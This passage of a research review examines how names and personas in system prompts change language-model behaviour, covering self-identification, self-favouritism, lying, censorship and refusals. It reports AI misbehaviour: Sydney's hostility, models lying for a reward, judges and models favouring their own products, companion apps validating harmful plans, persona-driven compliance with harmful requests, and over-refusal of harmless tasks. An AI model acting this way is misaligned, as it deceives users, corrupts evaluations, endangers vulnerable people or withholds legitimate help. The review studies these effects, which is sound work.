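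In the Gemma study, Jane was the persona most similar to the Assistant. The two shared features for tone and subject matter about twice as often as expected by chance. But Jane was also an English teacher, and a teacher already resembles a helpful assistant, so her name explains little of the similarity. The idea that telling a model "You are Jane" makes it more likely to claim a childhood or a body is still a prediction.

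An ordinary name can also become associated with a particular character. Many chatbots choose the name Nova for themselves. The forum post *Selection Pressures on LM Personas* argues that conversations with characters named Nova end up in later training text, which makes the character more likely to appear again. If so, a company that names its product Nova because it sounds pleasant may also get some of that character's behaviour.

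Sydney, the internal code name of the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, has the best-documented record of bad behaviour. Evan Hubinger collected screenshots of its hostile replies in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, including one that told a user "My rules are more important than not harming you". The name probably didn't cause this behaviour. Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, attribute Sydney's character to a strange, long system prompt and probably also to flawed training and a poor method of choosing words. Microsoft changed the system within weeks, but by then Sydney's conversations were spreading through news articles, blogs and social media, and they later entered the training text of newer models.

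Milička and Bednářová asked 12 models to write children's fables, many of them about humans and AI. Each model wrote 126 fables with no system prompt, 126 with only "You are Sydney" and 126 with Bing's original prompt. Given only the name, Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced strings of short, parallel sentences such as "I'm confused. I'm afraid. I made a mistake.", which the researchers recognize as a habit of the original Sydney. *Selection Pressures on LM Personas* likewise describes Sydney as "very much present" in Meta's LLaMA models, though this is an observation, not an experimental result.

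The fables are suggestive, but Milička and Bednářová didn't count how often Claude wrote this way without the name. Their clearest result is that Claude 3 Opus refused to write 59 of its 126 fables, and GPT-4o refused 25, when given the original prompt, which forbids the model to reveal the name Sydney and imposes many other rules. The task was harmless, and the long list of rules is a more likely cause of the refusals than the name.

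Nobody has yet reported how telling a model "You are Sydney" changes its refusals of harmful requests, and it is hard to predict whether it would refuse more or less often. Sydney was hostile to users but also fiercely protective of its rules, so a model that imitated it well might refuse more often, and much more rudely, than the ordinary Assistant.

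## What changes when a model is told it is a different product

A programmer can run GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, outside ChatGPT and put "You are Gemini" in its system prompt. Researchers tried many such swaps in 2025 and 2026, and found that some behaviours changed greatly while others did not change at all. This section first covers how reliably models identify themselves by their real names, then what a false name changes.

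### What models call themselves

Two surveys in 2026 asked models who they were without giving them a system prompt. In the smaller survey, 38 of 102 models named another system at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate, at 77%. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi". In the larger survey, which covered eight languages, about 60% of 190 models gave a wrong name at least once. One OpenAI model suggested "Google Assistant" when asked in French what to call it. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a wrong name only in Chinese.

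Counting the models that gave a wrong name at least once makes the problem look bigger than it is. The larger survey collected 320 answers from each model, so a model that gave a wrong name only 1% of the time would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.99³²⁰) of doing so at least once. In the smaller survey, with 56 answers per model, the chance would be about 43%. The median model in the larger survey gave a wrong name in less than 1% of its answers. Across all models the rate was about 8%, so a minority of models made most of the mistakes.

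Those models don't all have the same problem. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude at least 95% of the time. That would make sense if Moonshot had trained them on Claude's answers, which Anthropic accuses it of doing. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers but spread them over more than a dozen names, as if it had never learned its own. Some mistakes may come from training text in which ChatGPT is the usual example of an AI assistant.

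Users of finished products rarely see any of this, because the system prompt usually supplies the name. A model that calls itself Claude also doesn't necessarily behave like Claude. The survey results depended partly on which company ran each model. The smaller survey left out 25 models because every available host added hidden text to the input, and in the larger one Opus 4.8 gave wrong names more often through Google's cloud service than through Anthropic's own.

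### How GPT-4o lost and regained a preference for itself

Lehr and colleagues discovered by accident how much an identity line can matter. They gave models two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of 16 words, half of them pleasant (such as "love" and "peace") and half unpleasant (such as "war" and "agony"). The model had to write one of the two names after each word. An answer scored 100% if it paired every pleasant word with the model's own name and every unpleasant word with the rival's. A score of 50% meant no preference.

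On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o favoured its own name, averaging 98.4% against Gemini and 90.1% against Claude over 80 chats per comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured their own names, with averages between 86.7% and 97.0%. In a repeat of the GPT-4o test through OpenAI's programming interface, which adds no identity line, the averages fell to 52.7% and 51.3% over 240 queries per comparison.

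The model seemed unable to identify itself through the API. When the researchers asked which version of Claude it was, it routinely said it was based on Claude 2.0, but on the website it always corrected them. So they added one line, "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI", and the preference returned. They then gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash a rival's name and maker.

| Model and rival | Score when given its real name | Score when given the rival's name |
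|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o against Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o against Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o against Kingo | 92.3% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against Kingo | 91.5% | 5.5% |

A score near zero means the model gave almost all the pleasant words to the rival. Only Gemini's preference over GPT did not reverse, though it dropped to close to 50%.

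GPT-4o's 51.3% against Claude came from strong preferences in both directions. Of the 240 answers, 120 favoured GPT, 118 favoured Claude and two were ties. The reported effect size also implies that most answers were close to all-or-nothing. If the scores are rescaled to run from −1 to 1, their standard deviation is about 0.9, and the largest possible standard deviation is 1. GPT-4o picked a favourite in almost every chat even when it was given no name, and the identity line determined which one. This helps to explain how one line could have such a very large effect. It is also a reason to expect smaller effects in tasks where a model can give a moderate answer.

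To test whether models were just repeating what they had learned in training about famous products, Lehr and colleagues invented a product called Kingo and a maker called Ramp AI. When the system prompt included the line "You are Kingo", GPT-4o gave Kingo nearly every pleasant word. With the same line, it also gave Ramp AI all the pleasant words and OpenAI all the unpleasant ones.

This counts against the previous section's prediction that a newly invented name would have no specific effect until people wrote about it. A name with no history can change an answer if the question is about the assistant with that name, but it doesn't follow that Kingo would refuse different requests.

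### Is it the word, the identity or an act?

As a control, Lehr and colleagues wrote three versions of a prompt telling GPT-4o that it was *not* ChatGPT. Its scores against Gemini were 41.8%, 50.4% and 44.4%, compared with 94.3% when the prompt said that it was ChatGPT, so mentioning the name was not enough to produce the higher score.

The results for Gemini were less clear. It still scored between 77% and 87% in its own favour when the prompt said it was not Gemini. The appearance of the word in the prompt may have raised these scores, or the model may have favoured the name "Gemini" anyway. With one of the three wordings, GPT-4o also unexpectedly favoured Gemini more after being told that it was not Gemini. Lehr and colleagues accept that the mere presence of a name may have some influence, but argue that identity usually matters more.

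The paper also considers whether the models were playing a role, in which case an added instruction to be "neutral and unbiased" should stop them favouring themselves. With that instruction, GPT-4o's score fell only from 94.3% to 83.5%, and Gemini's hardly changed. However, GPT-4o declined the task 65 times, which it had not done before.

This doesn't rule out role-play. The task still required a name after every word, so the only obvious ways to stay neutral were to refuse or to split the words evenly. A model could also be playing ChatGPT as a product that thinks well of itself while claiming to be fair. If the persona selection model is right that the ordinary assistant is itself a character, there may be little difference between "really" being ChatGPT and playing it.

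A better argument comes from a version of the task that used pronouns. With no system prompt, GPT-4o assigned pleasant words to "I", "me" and "myself" and unpleasant ones to "they", "other" and "not me" in 99.9% of cases, and Gemini did so in 78.0%. The models apparently already associated "me" with "good", and the identity line specified which product "me" was. Human writing might produce the same pattern, since "other" and "not me" are not very warm expressions, but the models had not been asked to play a role.

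### Job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot

Lehr and colleagues recognize that a model's word associations may not predict its decisions. GPT-4o strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs in the same word-list task, but doesn't systematically favour men when choosing candidates for those jobs. So the researchers also asked the models for advice in three realistic situations. They posed as an executive considering a candidate for marketing manager who had praised one AI model and dismissed another, as a software firm considering a security product built on one of the models, and as a hospital considering a medical chatbot. The models answered four questions about each situation on a seven-point scale.

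When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave an average of 5.17 points across the four questions to the candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to the one who praised Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. The largest reversal was on the hospital question, even though the product descriptions stayed the same. As ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the safety of the GPT-powered chatbot at 4.77 and the Gemini-powered one at 4.61. As Gemini, it rated them at 4.57 and 5.12.

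Across the three situations, the models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests. If a customer had compared one randomly chosen rating of each option, the favoured option would have won 65.6% of the time. When the researchers repeated six variants with an instruction to be neutral, this figure fell only from 66.1% to 64.9%. In one exception, when correctly told it was Gemini, the model rated the Claude-powered medical chatbot slightly higher than the Gemini-powered one.

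A difference of a tenth of a point probably won't change who is hired as a marketing manager. The hospital case is more worrying because the biased answer concerns patients' safety, and because a purchaser might well ask an assistant to compare its maker's product with a competitor's. But the experiment shows only that the model made an unfair comparison, which doesn't mean it had become more willing to give dangerous medical advice.

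Lehr and colleagues suggest that changes of identity may explain why some jailbreaks work, because a model that takes on the identity of a less careful system may also adopt its behaviour. That is plausible, but they measured word choices and ratings, not answers to harmful requests. The line telling the model its identity also named the maker, so the experiments don't fully separate the effect of the product name from that of the maker's name.

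GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now old models. Lehr and colleagues chose them partly because newer models that reason before answering were harder to confuse. Four such models answered 320 identity questions and gave the right model family in all but six answers.

In January 2026 the researchers repeated the word task on four open models. When the prompt gave a model a rival's name, the score for its real name fell from 64.3% to 6.3% for Llama 3.3, from 99.1% to 31.8% for Qwen3, from 95.8% to 60.6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 91.3% to 39.3% for Mistral Large 3. The effect was therefore not limited to GPT-4o and Gemini. Llama, Qwen3 and Mistral went from favouring their real name to favouring the rival's, while DeepSeek still favoured its real name, but less strongly.

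### Seven models under Claude's name

An experiment in July 2026 measured behaviour more relevant to safety. The researchers added one line, such as "You are Claude", to the system prompts of seven models and tested whether the models lied or evaded politically sensitive questions. They were especially interested in GLM 5.2, a Chinese model from Zhipu, and Kimi K3, Moonshot's newer model, because users had reported that both sometimes claimed to be Claude.

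Most models accepted whatever name they were given. In 29 of 38 combinations of model and false name, the model gave the false name at least 90% of the time. Some also changed their stated knowledge cutoff. Without a system prompt, Kimi K3 called itself Claude in four answers out of ten, but when told "You are Claude", it agreed in only five out of ten. Three days later the unprompted claims had disappeared, probably because Moonshot had changed something on its servers. Ryan Greenblatt studied the same model separately and found that most such claims came in response to one phrasing of the question.

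The biggest change was on subjects that the Chinese government censors. GLM gave uncensored answers to 17% of these questions under its default identity and 85% when told it was Claude. When the prompt instead placed GLM's developer in the West, the rate was 62–81%, compared with 27% when it placed the developer in Beijing. The name seems to have affected GLM's answers by signalling which country's rules applied.

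Qwen3-235B gave no uncensored answers under any identity. An outside filter blocked 40 of 48 requests to Kimi before they reached the model, so the name in the prompt could not affect them. The Western models gave uncensored answers more than 95% of the time whatever their assigned name, including a Chinese one.

These results bear directly on honesty, since GLM's default answers on such subjects were often fluent and evasive. They rest on only six questions, which the researchers asked repeatedly to get 48 answers per condition. The change from 17% to 85% is too large to dismiss, but it may not extend to other political topics.

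The tests of lying need more careful interpretation. In one of five scenarios, a hiring manager asks whether the model has finished summarizing a 50-page document that doesn't exist, and promises to hire only candidates who say yes. GLM invented a summary when it had no system prompt, but refused to lie when told it was Claude.

Taken alone, GLM's overall results look like a triumph for Claude's name:

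| GLM's system prompt | Share of deceptive answers |
|---|---|
| None | 63–69% |
| Date only | 43% |
| "You are Claude" | 22% |
| Other assistant identities, including ChatGPT and GLM | 20–40% |

But a prompt containing only the date produced more than half of the drop from 69% to 22%. A generic "helpful assistant" identity and GLM's own name had effects similar to Claude's, so the rest of the drop was not specific to Claude. In the scenario with the clearest lie, every assistant identity reduced lying from 88% to zero. The best explanation is that an empty prompt makes GLM behave less like an assistant, and that almost any sign of normal use restores that behaviour. A tester who compared only "no prompt" with "You are Claude" would have wrongly attributed the drop to Claude's reputation.

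Being told it was Claude didn't make every model lie less. Llama 3.3 70B lied in 74% of cases when given no identity and in 87% when told it was Claude, while Gemma 3 27B's rate rose from 87% to 97%. The researchers suspect that the identity line made these models more likely to treat the scenario as a game. Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 almost never lied, with or without the Claude line. The scenarios openly offered a reward for lying and lasted one exchange, so they measure willingness to lie in an artificial situation, not the ability to deceive people over a long period.

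GLM's style also changed. It used phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" in 42% of answers when told it was Claude and in 12% when given no identity. The real Claude Sonnet 4.6 used them in 88%. But GLM also used "I appreciate" in 61% of its answers, compared with 1% for Sonnet, so it had learned an exaggerated version of Claude's style. Kimi's style hardly changed. Its safety results already resembled Claude's, but they resembled GPT-5.2's just as much, so they are weak evidence that Kimi had a hidden Claude character.

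The researchers' wider tests of GLM covered refusals, flattery, personality questionnaires and economic games. Most of the other measures in these tests stayed about the same when the model's name changed. Some behaviours in other models also persisted under a different name. Gemma responded to repeated rejection with growing distress and ended the conversation in all nine trials, even when its prompt called it Claude. No other model started doing this when its prompt called it Gemma.

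These effects may be limited partly because a name contains little information. In another set of experiments, researchers gave 13 models different descriptions of themselves and asked how they would feel about switching to another description. Models that had only a name and the words "an AI assistant" preferred another identity 84% of the time. Models with a fuller description, for example as a set of weights or as a lasting character, usually preferred to keep it. These were stated preferences, which may not predict behaviour. But *The Artificial Self* reports that changing what a model regards as itself can alter its actions as much as giving it different goals, though such descriptions change much more than a product name.

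### Refusals and self-promotion in Gemma

Danilo Canivel looked at refusals more directly in *Who Do You Think You Are?* (2026), a series of posts about Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. Canivel asked the model 129 questions under each of six corporate identity conditions. The assigned identity had no measurable effect on refusals or answer length, but it did make the model promote its supposed maker. Of the relevant answers, 77.1% were self-promotional when the assigned maker was Google, and 95.8% were when it was NovaCorp, an invented company.

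NovaCorp, like Kingo, had no reputation for the model to draw on. Canivel therefore attributes the promotion to instruction-following, in which the model acts as a good representative of whatever company the prompt names. The lack of a change in refusals is useful evidence but not very precise, because the 129 questions also had to cover self-promotion and length. The test could easily have missed a change of several percentage points.

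Canivel also looked for a representation of corporate identity inside the model. A simple classifier could identify the assigned identity from the model's activations, but a classifier given only the words did equally well. Canivel found no sign that Gemma had combined those words into a more general representation of its identity. Danilov and colleagues did find a feature for being Gemma in a related model, so this result probably applies to identities assigned in a prompt, not to the identity trained into the weights.

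In the second half of the project, Canivel trained copies of Gemma on business material about invented companies, with 100 examples per copy and no instructions about when to refuse. The copy trained on material about SafeFirst, a safety-focused company, refused 26 of 30 borderline requests without a system prompt, compared with 18 for the original model. Canivel concluded at the time that the model had inferred that caution would serve SafeFirst's business.

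A later control undermined this explanation. *Technical AI Safety* (2026), Canivel's project summary, describes another copy of the model that was trained on similarly written material about CautionCorp, a logistics company. That copy refused 25 of the 30 requests (83.3%). A logistics company has no special reason to avoid borderline requests, so the model had apparently picked up a habit of refusing along with the cautious writing style. Canivel saw the same effect in a second small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

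The statistical evidence is also weaker than it first appears. For SafeFirst against the original model, Canivel reports p = 0.020 from a test for an increase only. A test for a change in either direction gives p = 0.039 on the same counts. For SafeFirst against OpenCommons, a less cautious company, the second test raises p from 0.036 to 0.072, which is no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

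The most alarming result, a drop in refusals to 10%, has little to do with names. It came from training on harmless business documents with a larger add-on to the model's weights than the small one Canivel had used. A company that trains a model on its brand material could therefore damage the model's safety by accident, even if putting the brand name in the system prompt would have had no measurable effect. By contrast, self-promotion fell to zero in every trained copy once Canivel removed the system prompt.

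### An identity line during training

Identity lines may also matter when developers change a model's weights. Narrow training can have broad harmful effects, known as emergent misalignment, as in the insecure code experiments described earlier. One group produced this effect by training models on unpopular aesthetic preferences. The models became less misaligned when the training left out their usual identity prompt than when it included it. Training designed to confuse a model about its identity could make the misalignment worse.

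A critic pointed out that this apparently strong evidence that a sense of identity spreads bad behaviour could have other explanations. Any text that appeared both in training and in the later test could trigger the bad behaviour, whether or not it contained a name. The words "helpful assistant" in the default prompt might also cause the effect. The critic asked for much the same controls as those in the bare-name test.

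The researchers had not run those comparisons. They suspected that the prompt's meaning mattered little and that even gibberish might work if the model had seen it consistently during post-training. They also found that the main pattern remained when they removed the system prompt from the final test, which is evidence against a simple reminder effect. The critic also objected to their main measure, the TruthfulQA benchmark, because it tests both knowledge and honesty, so a lower score need not mean that a model intends to deceive. The researchers reported a similar general trend on another set of questions.

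If the gibberish theory is right, an identity line can affect safety without the model treating it as an identity. Renaming Harbor to Rosie might then matter because the line no longer matches the one from training, and "You are Velt" might have the same effect. Testing several invented names would help show this, but only if the tester also made other changes to the line while keeping the name Harbor.

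### When favouritism becomes a safety problem

Developers increasingly use AI models to grade the work of other models. A grading model's bias towards its own product could affect which answers a developer rewards or which system passes a test, even if the grading model never receives a harmful request.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) tested ten models as judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To rule out a model's preference for its own writing style, each model chose 20 ingredients for a story from a fixed list of 200 sentences, and the judges scored the choices without reading any story. The models had recognizable tastes, but they all chose from the same sentences.

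When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but nearly all the other judges also gave Kimi's selections high scores. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the researchers found an average advantage of 0.18 points for a judge's own selections. Also excluding two judges that gave almost everything similar scores reduced the advantage to 0.003 points.

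Each judge then saw selections labelled either as its own or as the work of "another language model", and half of the labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored an average of 0.43 points higher than those with the other label, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. Compared with their earlier scores without labels, six judges scored selections higher when they were labelled as their own and lower when they were labelled as another model's.

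The labels contained no product names, so the experiment complements the one on Kingo. It suggests that newer models still respond to being told that something is theirs, but it doesn't show whether the name "Claude" or "Gemini" would add to the effect. An earlier study by Saraf and colleagues, which Chae and colleagues discuss, labelled AI-written blog posts with real product names. The Claude label raised scores from three commercial judges and the Gemini label lowered them, so Gemini, one of the judges, gave lower scores to work under its own name. A product's reputation can therefore counteract a judge's preference for itself.

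The bias can also lower scores. When Chae and colleagues repeated their test on research proposals, the judges scored proposals presented as their own 0.20 points higher overall on a ten-point scale, and higher for novelty and excitement, but 0.12 points lower for feasibility. If safety scores behaved like feasibility scores, a judge might give its own work lower safety scores. Chae and colleagues did not test safety scoring, so the direction of any bias there is unknown.

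Hiding the source of an answer from the judge is an easy precaution. In the Claude identity swap, GPT-4.1 decided which answers were deceptive, and the answers were judged again with the assigned identities concealed to check its decisions. The largest difference in deception rates was about 47 percentage points whether or not the identities were concealed.

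## Assigned personas and refusals

Nearly all research on labels and refusals concerns what deployers add to a bare name such as "You are Rosie". They might add a trait ("You are warm and cooperative"), a job ("You are a customer service clerk") or a full character with a past and a way of talking. Some also train the model on that character's lines. The results apply to names only if some of the effect remains when these additions are removed.

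A refusal in this research can also mean that the model declined to adopt the persona. Refusing to fill in a questionnaire as Rosa Luxemburg, for example, does not make a model safer.

### Early experiments with famous names

In *Toxicity in CHATGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They used the system prompt to assign it 90 personas, including dictators, athletes and business leaders, and asked it for remarks about countries, religions, professions and other subjects. Most of the requests called for negative remarks. An automatic tool rated each remark's toxicity from 0 (harmless) to 1 (extremely rude or hateful), and the researchers kept the highest of five ratings. They also estimated how often the model answered such requests instead of refusing.

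| Persona | Toxicity | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| "A good person" | 0.06 | 17% |
| "A normal person" | 0.14 | 38% |
| "A bad person" | 0.62 | 96% |
| Businesspeople (average) | 0.15 | 52% |
| Dictators (average) | 0.40 | 86% |

The "a bad person" row is unsurprising, since that persona is practically an instruction to be toxic. But the "a normal person" persona also nearly tripled the share of requests the model answered, although the answers were hardly more toxic than before. Having any persona at all seems to have made this model less likely to refuse.

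But the prompt also told the model to "speak exactly like" the persona and to copy its style and choice of words. Even the study's 12 ordinary names from six countries came with this instruction, so no condition tested a name alone. The gap between dictators and businesspeople is better evidence about names, because the instruction was the same for both groups and the prompt didn't describe anyone. The difference must have come from what the model had learned about the people named.

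Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, used a much shorter prompt, "You are a" followed by the persona. They gave seven models 162 personas, including professions, religions, ethnic groups and politicians, and had them answer questions from five datasets. As a control, which many later studies lack, they used thirty prompts that assigned "a helpful assistant" or a paraphrase of it to measure how much the answers varied when only the wording changed.

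In all seven models, refusal rates varied more among politicians, among ideologies and among specific professions than among the 30 paraphrases. The most striking gap was in GPT-4, which, on a questionnaire about attitudes such as altruism, declined 22.82% of the time as Rosa Luxemburg, the socialist revolutionary, and 97.85% of the time as Jörg Haider, the Austrian far-right leader. A famous name alone could therefore change the refusal rate by 75 percentage points. However, GPT-4 was declining to speak for a real person, which is different from declining to explain how to make a weapon, and the reason it gave applied equally to Luxemburg and Haider.

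Gemma-7B refused 28.73% of questions when assigned the persona "black person" and 3.00% when assigned "african-american person". The terms differ slightly in meaning, but someone choosing between them would have no reason to expect one to produce more than nine times as many refusals.

The later paper *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 personas that differed in gender, race, religion or disability on 16 models, with three tasks and nine paraphrases of the prompt. Some personas still made some models refuse harmless requests more often, but the effect was smaller in more capable models. The researchers concluded that earlier work had overestimated the effect of personas and that other factors might explain part of it.

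### A name, a sentence and a job title

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has a default system prompt that states its name and maker and calls it a helpful assistant. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* compares this prompt with an empty one, using harmful requests from three safety benchmarks. This comparison is close to a test of the name alone.

| System prompt | Refusals on HarmBench | Refusals on JailbreakBench | Refusals on PKU-SafeRLHF |
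|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 62.0% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| Default Qwen identity | 62.0% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Average of 12 personas | 62.3% | 53.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety Monitor, full description | 66.8% | 69.6% | 65.6% |

The identity line made almost no difference. The researchers used only 79 requests from JailbreakBench, so the apparent gain there amounts to two requests. Qwen may know its own name from training, though, so the empty prompt may not have left it nameless. A new name such as Velt could still have an effect that this comparison would miss.

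The average of the 12 personas is also very close to the result for the empty prompt. This is evidence against the idea that assigning any persona at all lowers refusals, but the 12 included both a "compliant" assistant and the Safety Monitor, so opposite effects may have cancelled out.

A sentence describing a trait adds slightly more than a name. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Joy Bose gave gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, a version of a classic psychology experiment. The model had to divide points between members of two groups that differed in something trivial, such as whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. In half the conditions, the groups instead had nonsense names and a coin flip decided membership. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task.

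Without a persona, the model refused to divide the points in 10.0–23.8% of trials across conditions. When Bose added one sentence describing the model as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony, refusals fell to 0.0–3.8%. A sentence describing it as sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others had nearly the same effect, reducing refusals to 1.9–4.4%.

If the traits had caused the drop, opposite traits should have had different effects. The model may have become more willing once it had some identity, as GPT-3.5 apparently did when it played "a normal person". Both sentences may also have sounded like descriptions of a human participant, and participants in such studies share out points. Or perhaps any additional sentence would have had the same effect. The bare-name test that Bose proposes would help to decide between these explanations, as would testing a sentence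 of similar length about something irrelevant.

The personas reduced over-refusal rather than safety, because dividing points between admirers of Klee and Kandinsky harms nobody. The result comes from one model and one kind of task, and the 160 trials per condition repeated only a few items. The personas' effect on requests for dangerous help is unknown.

A job title gives the model more guidance about what to do. The Safety Monitor persona came in three lengths. The full description, about 150 tokens long, raised JailbreakBench refusals from 53.2% to 70.9%, a gain of 17.7 points. The shortest version, "You are a safety monitor," raised them by 8.9 points. Out of 79 requests, that is 14 more refusals with the full description and 7 more with the shortest version.

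So half of the effect remained when the researchers removed nearly all of the persona's content, though the job title they kept is itself a hint to refuse, unlike "Rosie". The full description also included an instruction to avoid refusing harmless requests. These benchmarks contained only harmful requests, so the results don't show whether the model became better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones (a higher d') or more willing to refuse in general (a lower c).

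The same persona did not increase refusals in two models trained to imitate the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. This training had erased their earlier safety training, so they refused almost no harmful requests under any prompt. A persona can strengthen a model's existing tendency to refuse, but it apparently can't restore one that the model has lost. Even the shortest expert personas also lowered Qwen's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 71.6% to 68.0%.

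### Full characters in long conversations

A full character gives the model a personality and a way of speaking that may conflict with its usual manners. *Persistent Personas?* found that models playing characters initially followed more harmful requests and also refused more harmless ones, and it tested whether these effects lasted. Its eight fictional characters included the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, the manager from *The Office*.

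The researchers had each of seven models hold conversations of more than 100 exchanges, both with and without a persona. Some conversations were interviews that asked the character about its life or favourite books. Others were ordinary tasks, such as planning a trip to Lyon. The researchers then cut each conversation at ten points, from start to end, and added a test question at each point so they could ask the same question after no conversation, a short one or a very long one.

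As the conversations grew longer, the models playing characters refused more harmful requests, and their behaviour approached that of the same models without a persona. At the start, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, discussed pressure points when asked about hurting someone. After 102 exchanges it refused, although its system prompt still assigned it the Lestat persona. The characters' personalities also faded, and did so faster in conversations about tasks. The likely reason is that a short description at the start of a conversation has less influence as more text follows it.

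By contrast, the characters became more likely to refuse harmless requests (over-refusal) during the interviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing the teenager Juno MacGuff, refused to give Minnie Mouse's home address, saying Juno was not "some Disney character's personal assistant". Without a persona, the same model explained that Minnie lives in a fictional world.

This fading offers little protection in practice. The test conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, so most users will leave before the persona fades much. A service might also prevent the fading by repeating the persona's description every few messages. Long conversations can also move a model away from its default behaviour. Lu and colleagues found that this happened to models with no assigned role when simulated users talked about their feelings.

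Assigning a persona changed the behaviour of larger models less, but the changes were statistically significant even in Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only closed commercial model in the study.

### When a model is trained on a character

Some developers of role-playing products train the model on a character's dialogue because a description in the system prompt gives a weaker imitation. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects refusals by training 95 copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on one character each. The original model refused 98.46% of 520 harmful requests, while the trained copies refused 74.78% on average.

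Refusal rates varied widely between characters. A copy trained as Freddy Krueger, the murderer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.5% of harmful requests, and one trained as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The copies trained as Stephen Hawking and Queen Catherine refused 88.9% and 94.0%.

Training itself probably explains some of the loss, since earlier studies found that even harmless training data can weaken refusals. That would account for the decline in the copy trained as Hawking, who isn't associated with crime. The 65-point gap between the Hawking and Krueger copies is harder to explain without the characters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of their names, because the training text also contained their opinions, threats and style of speech. A model trained on Krueger's lines under a harmless-sounding name might have become just as dangerous.

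The size of the drop in refusals also depended on the underlying model. In a comparison with ten characters, the average refusal rate fell from 98.5% to 76.4% for Llama, from 99.0% to 88.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 99.4% to 93.1% for Gemma-2-9B.

Zhao and colleagues also developed a way to keep the character and lose less of the safety. They compare how probable each training answer is under two system prompts. One describes the character, and the other also contains unsafe instructions. For a question *x* and the character's answer *y*, they flag the example if

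P(*y* | *x*, character and unsafe instructions) > P(*y* | *x*, character)

The flagged examples are those that an unsafe version of the character would be more likely to produce. They made up about 41% of Gaston's examples but only 20% of Hawking's. The model still learns from all the examples, but training now minimizes

imitation error + λ × change from the original model on flagged examples

where λ sets how strongly to discourage such changes. With this method, Llama's average refusals for the ten characters rose from 76.4% to 92.5%, and its role-playing score stayed about the same. A good part of the damage was therefore avoidable, and a villain's manner of speaking doesn't have to bring all of the villain's compliance with it.

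### Replika and Character.AI

Companion apps combine many of these elements in products that people use for emotional support. Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested two of them, Replika and Character.AI, in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to simulate nine users, the "personas" of the title. Eight had depression, an anxiety disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, and the ninth was an incel, a member of an online community of men who resent women for rejecting them.

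Each simulated user first chatted with Replika about everyday matters, to build a history, and then brought up risky subjects in a series of scenarios. GPT-5 judged 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies to be harmful, although the study's breakdown by type of user adds up to about 14.2%. The rate for Character.AI, with the same users and scenarios, was 35.7%.

Replika typically failed by agreeing with users. About 91% of its replies supported or echoed what the user had said, and only 1.4% rejected it or set a boundary. It told a depressed user who was withdrawing from other people, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." It also encouraged a user with an eating disorder to stick to a plan to restrict food. But GPT-5 rated none of the replies in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts as harmful, perhaps because Replika has safeguards for the most explicit danger signs.

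The percentages deserve some caution. In a sample of 250 exchanges, GPT-5's judgement of harm matched a human's 86.8% of the time. If about 15% of those replies were harmful, a judge that called every reply harmless would have matched the human almost as often. The researchers also deliberately chose risky users and scenarios, so the figures don't show how often either app gives harmful replies in everyday use.

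These results also do not show that the companions' identities caused the harm. Replika was tested only in boyfriend or girlfriend mode. A model playing a devoted partner may disagree less often, but the app's underlying model, instructions and training could all have had the same effect. Character.AI offers a huge number of characters, so any rate for the platform depends on which ones a tester picks, and a gentle tutor might do much better than a jealous lover. A more informative test would send the same simulated users to Replika as a friend and as a partner, and then change only the companion's name.

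### Can the direction be predicted?

Villain personas trained into a model behave much as one would expect. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* that simple personas in a system prompt are less predictable. They translated the "speak exactly like" instruction from Deshpande and colleagues into Chinese and gave it to four models, along with requests for good, bad or toxic remarks about 240 social groups. They counted a request as refused only if the model refused it all three times they tried it.

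| Model | "A good person" | "A normal person" | "A bad person" and similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | Fewer refusals | Fewer | Fewer |
| Ernie 4.5 Turbo | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| DeepSeek-V3 | More | More | More |
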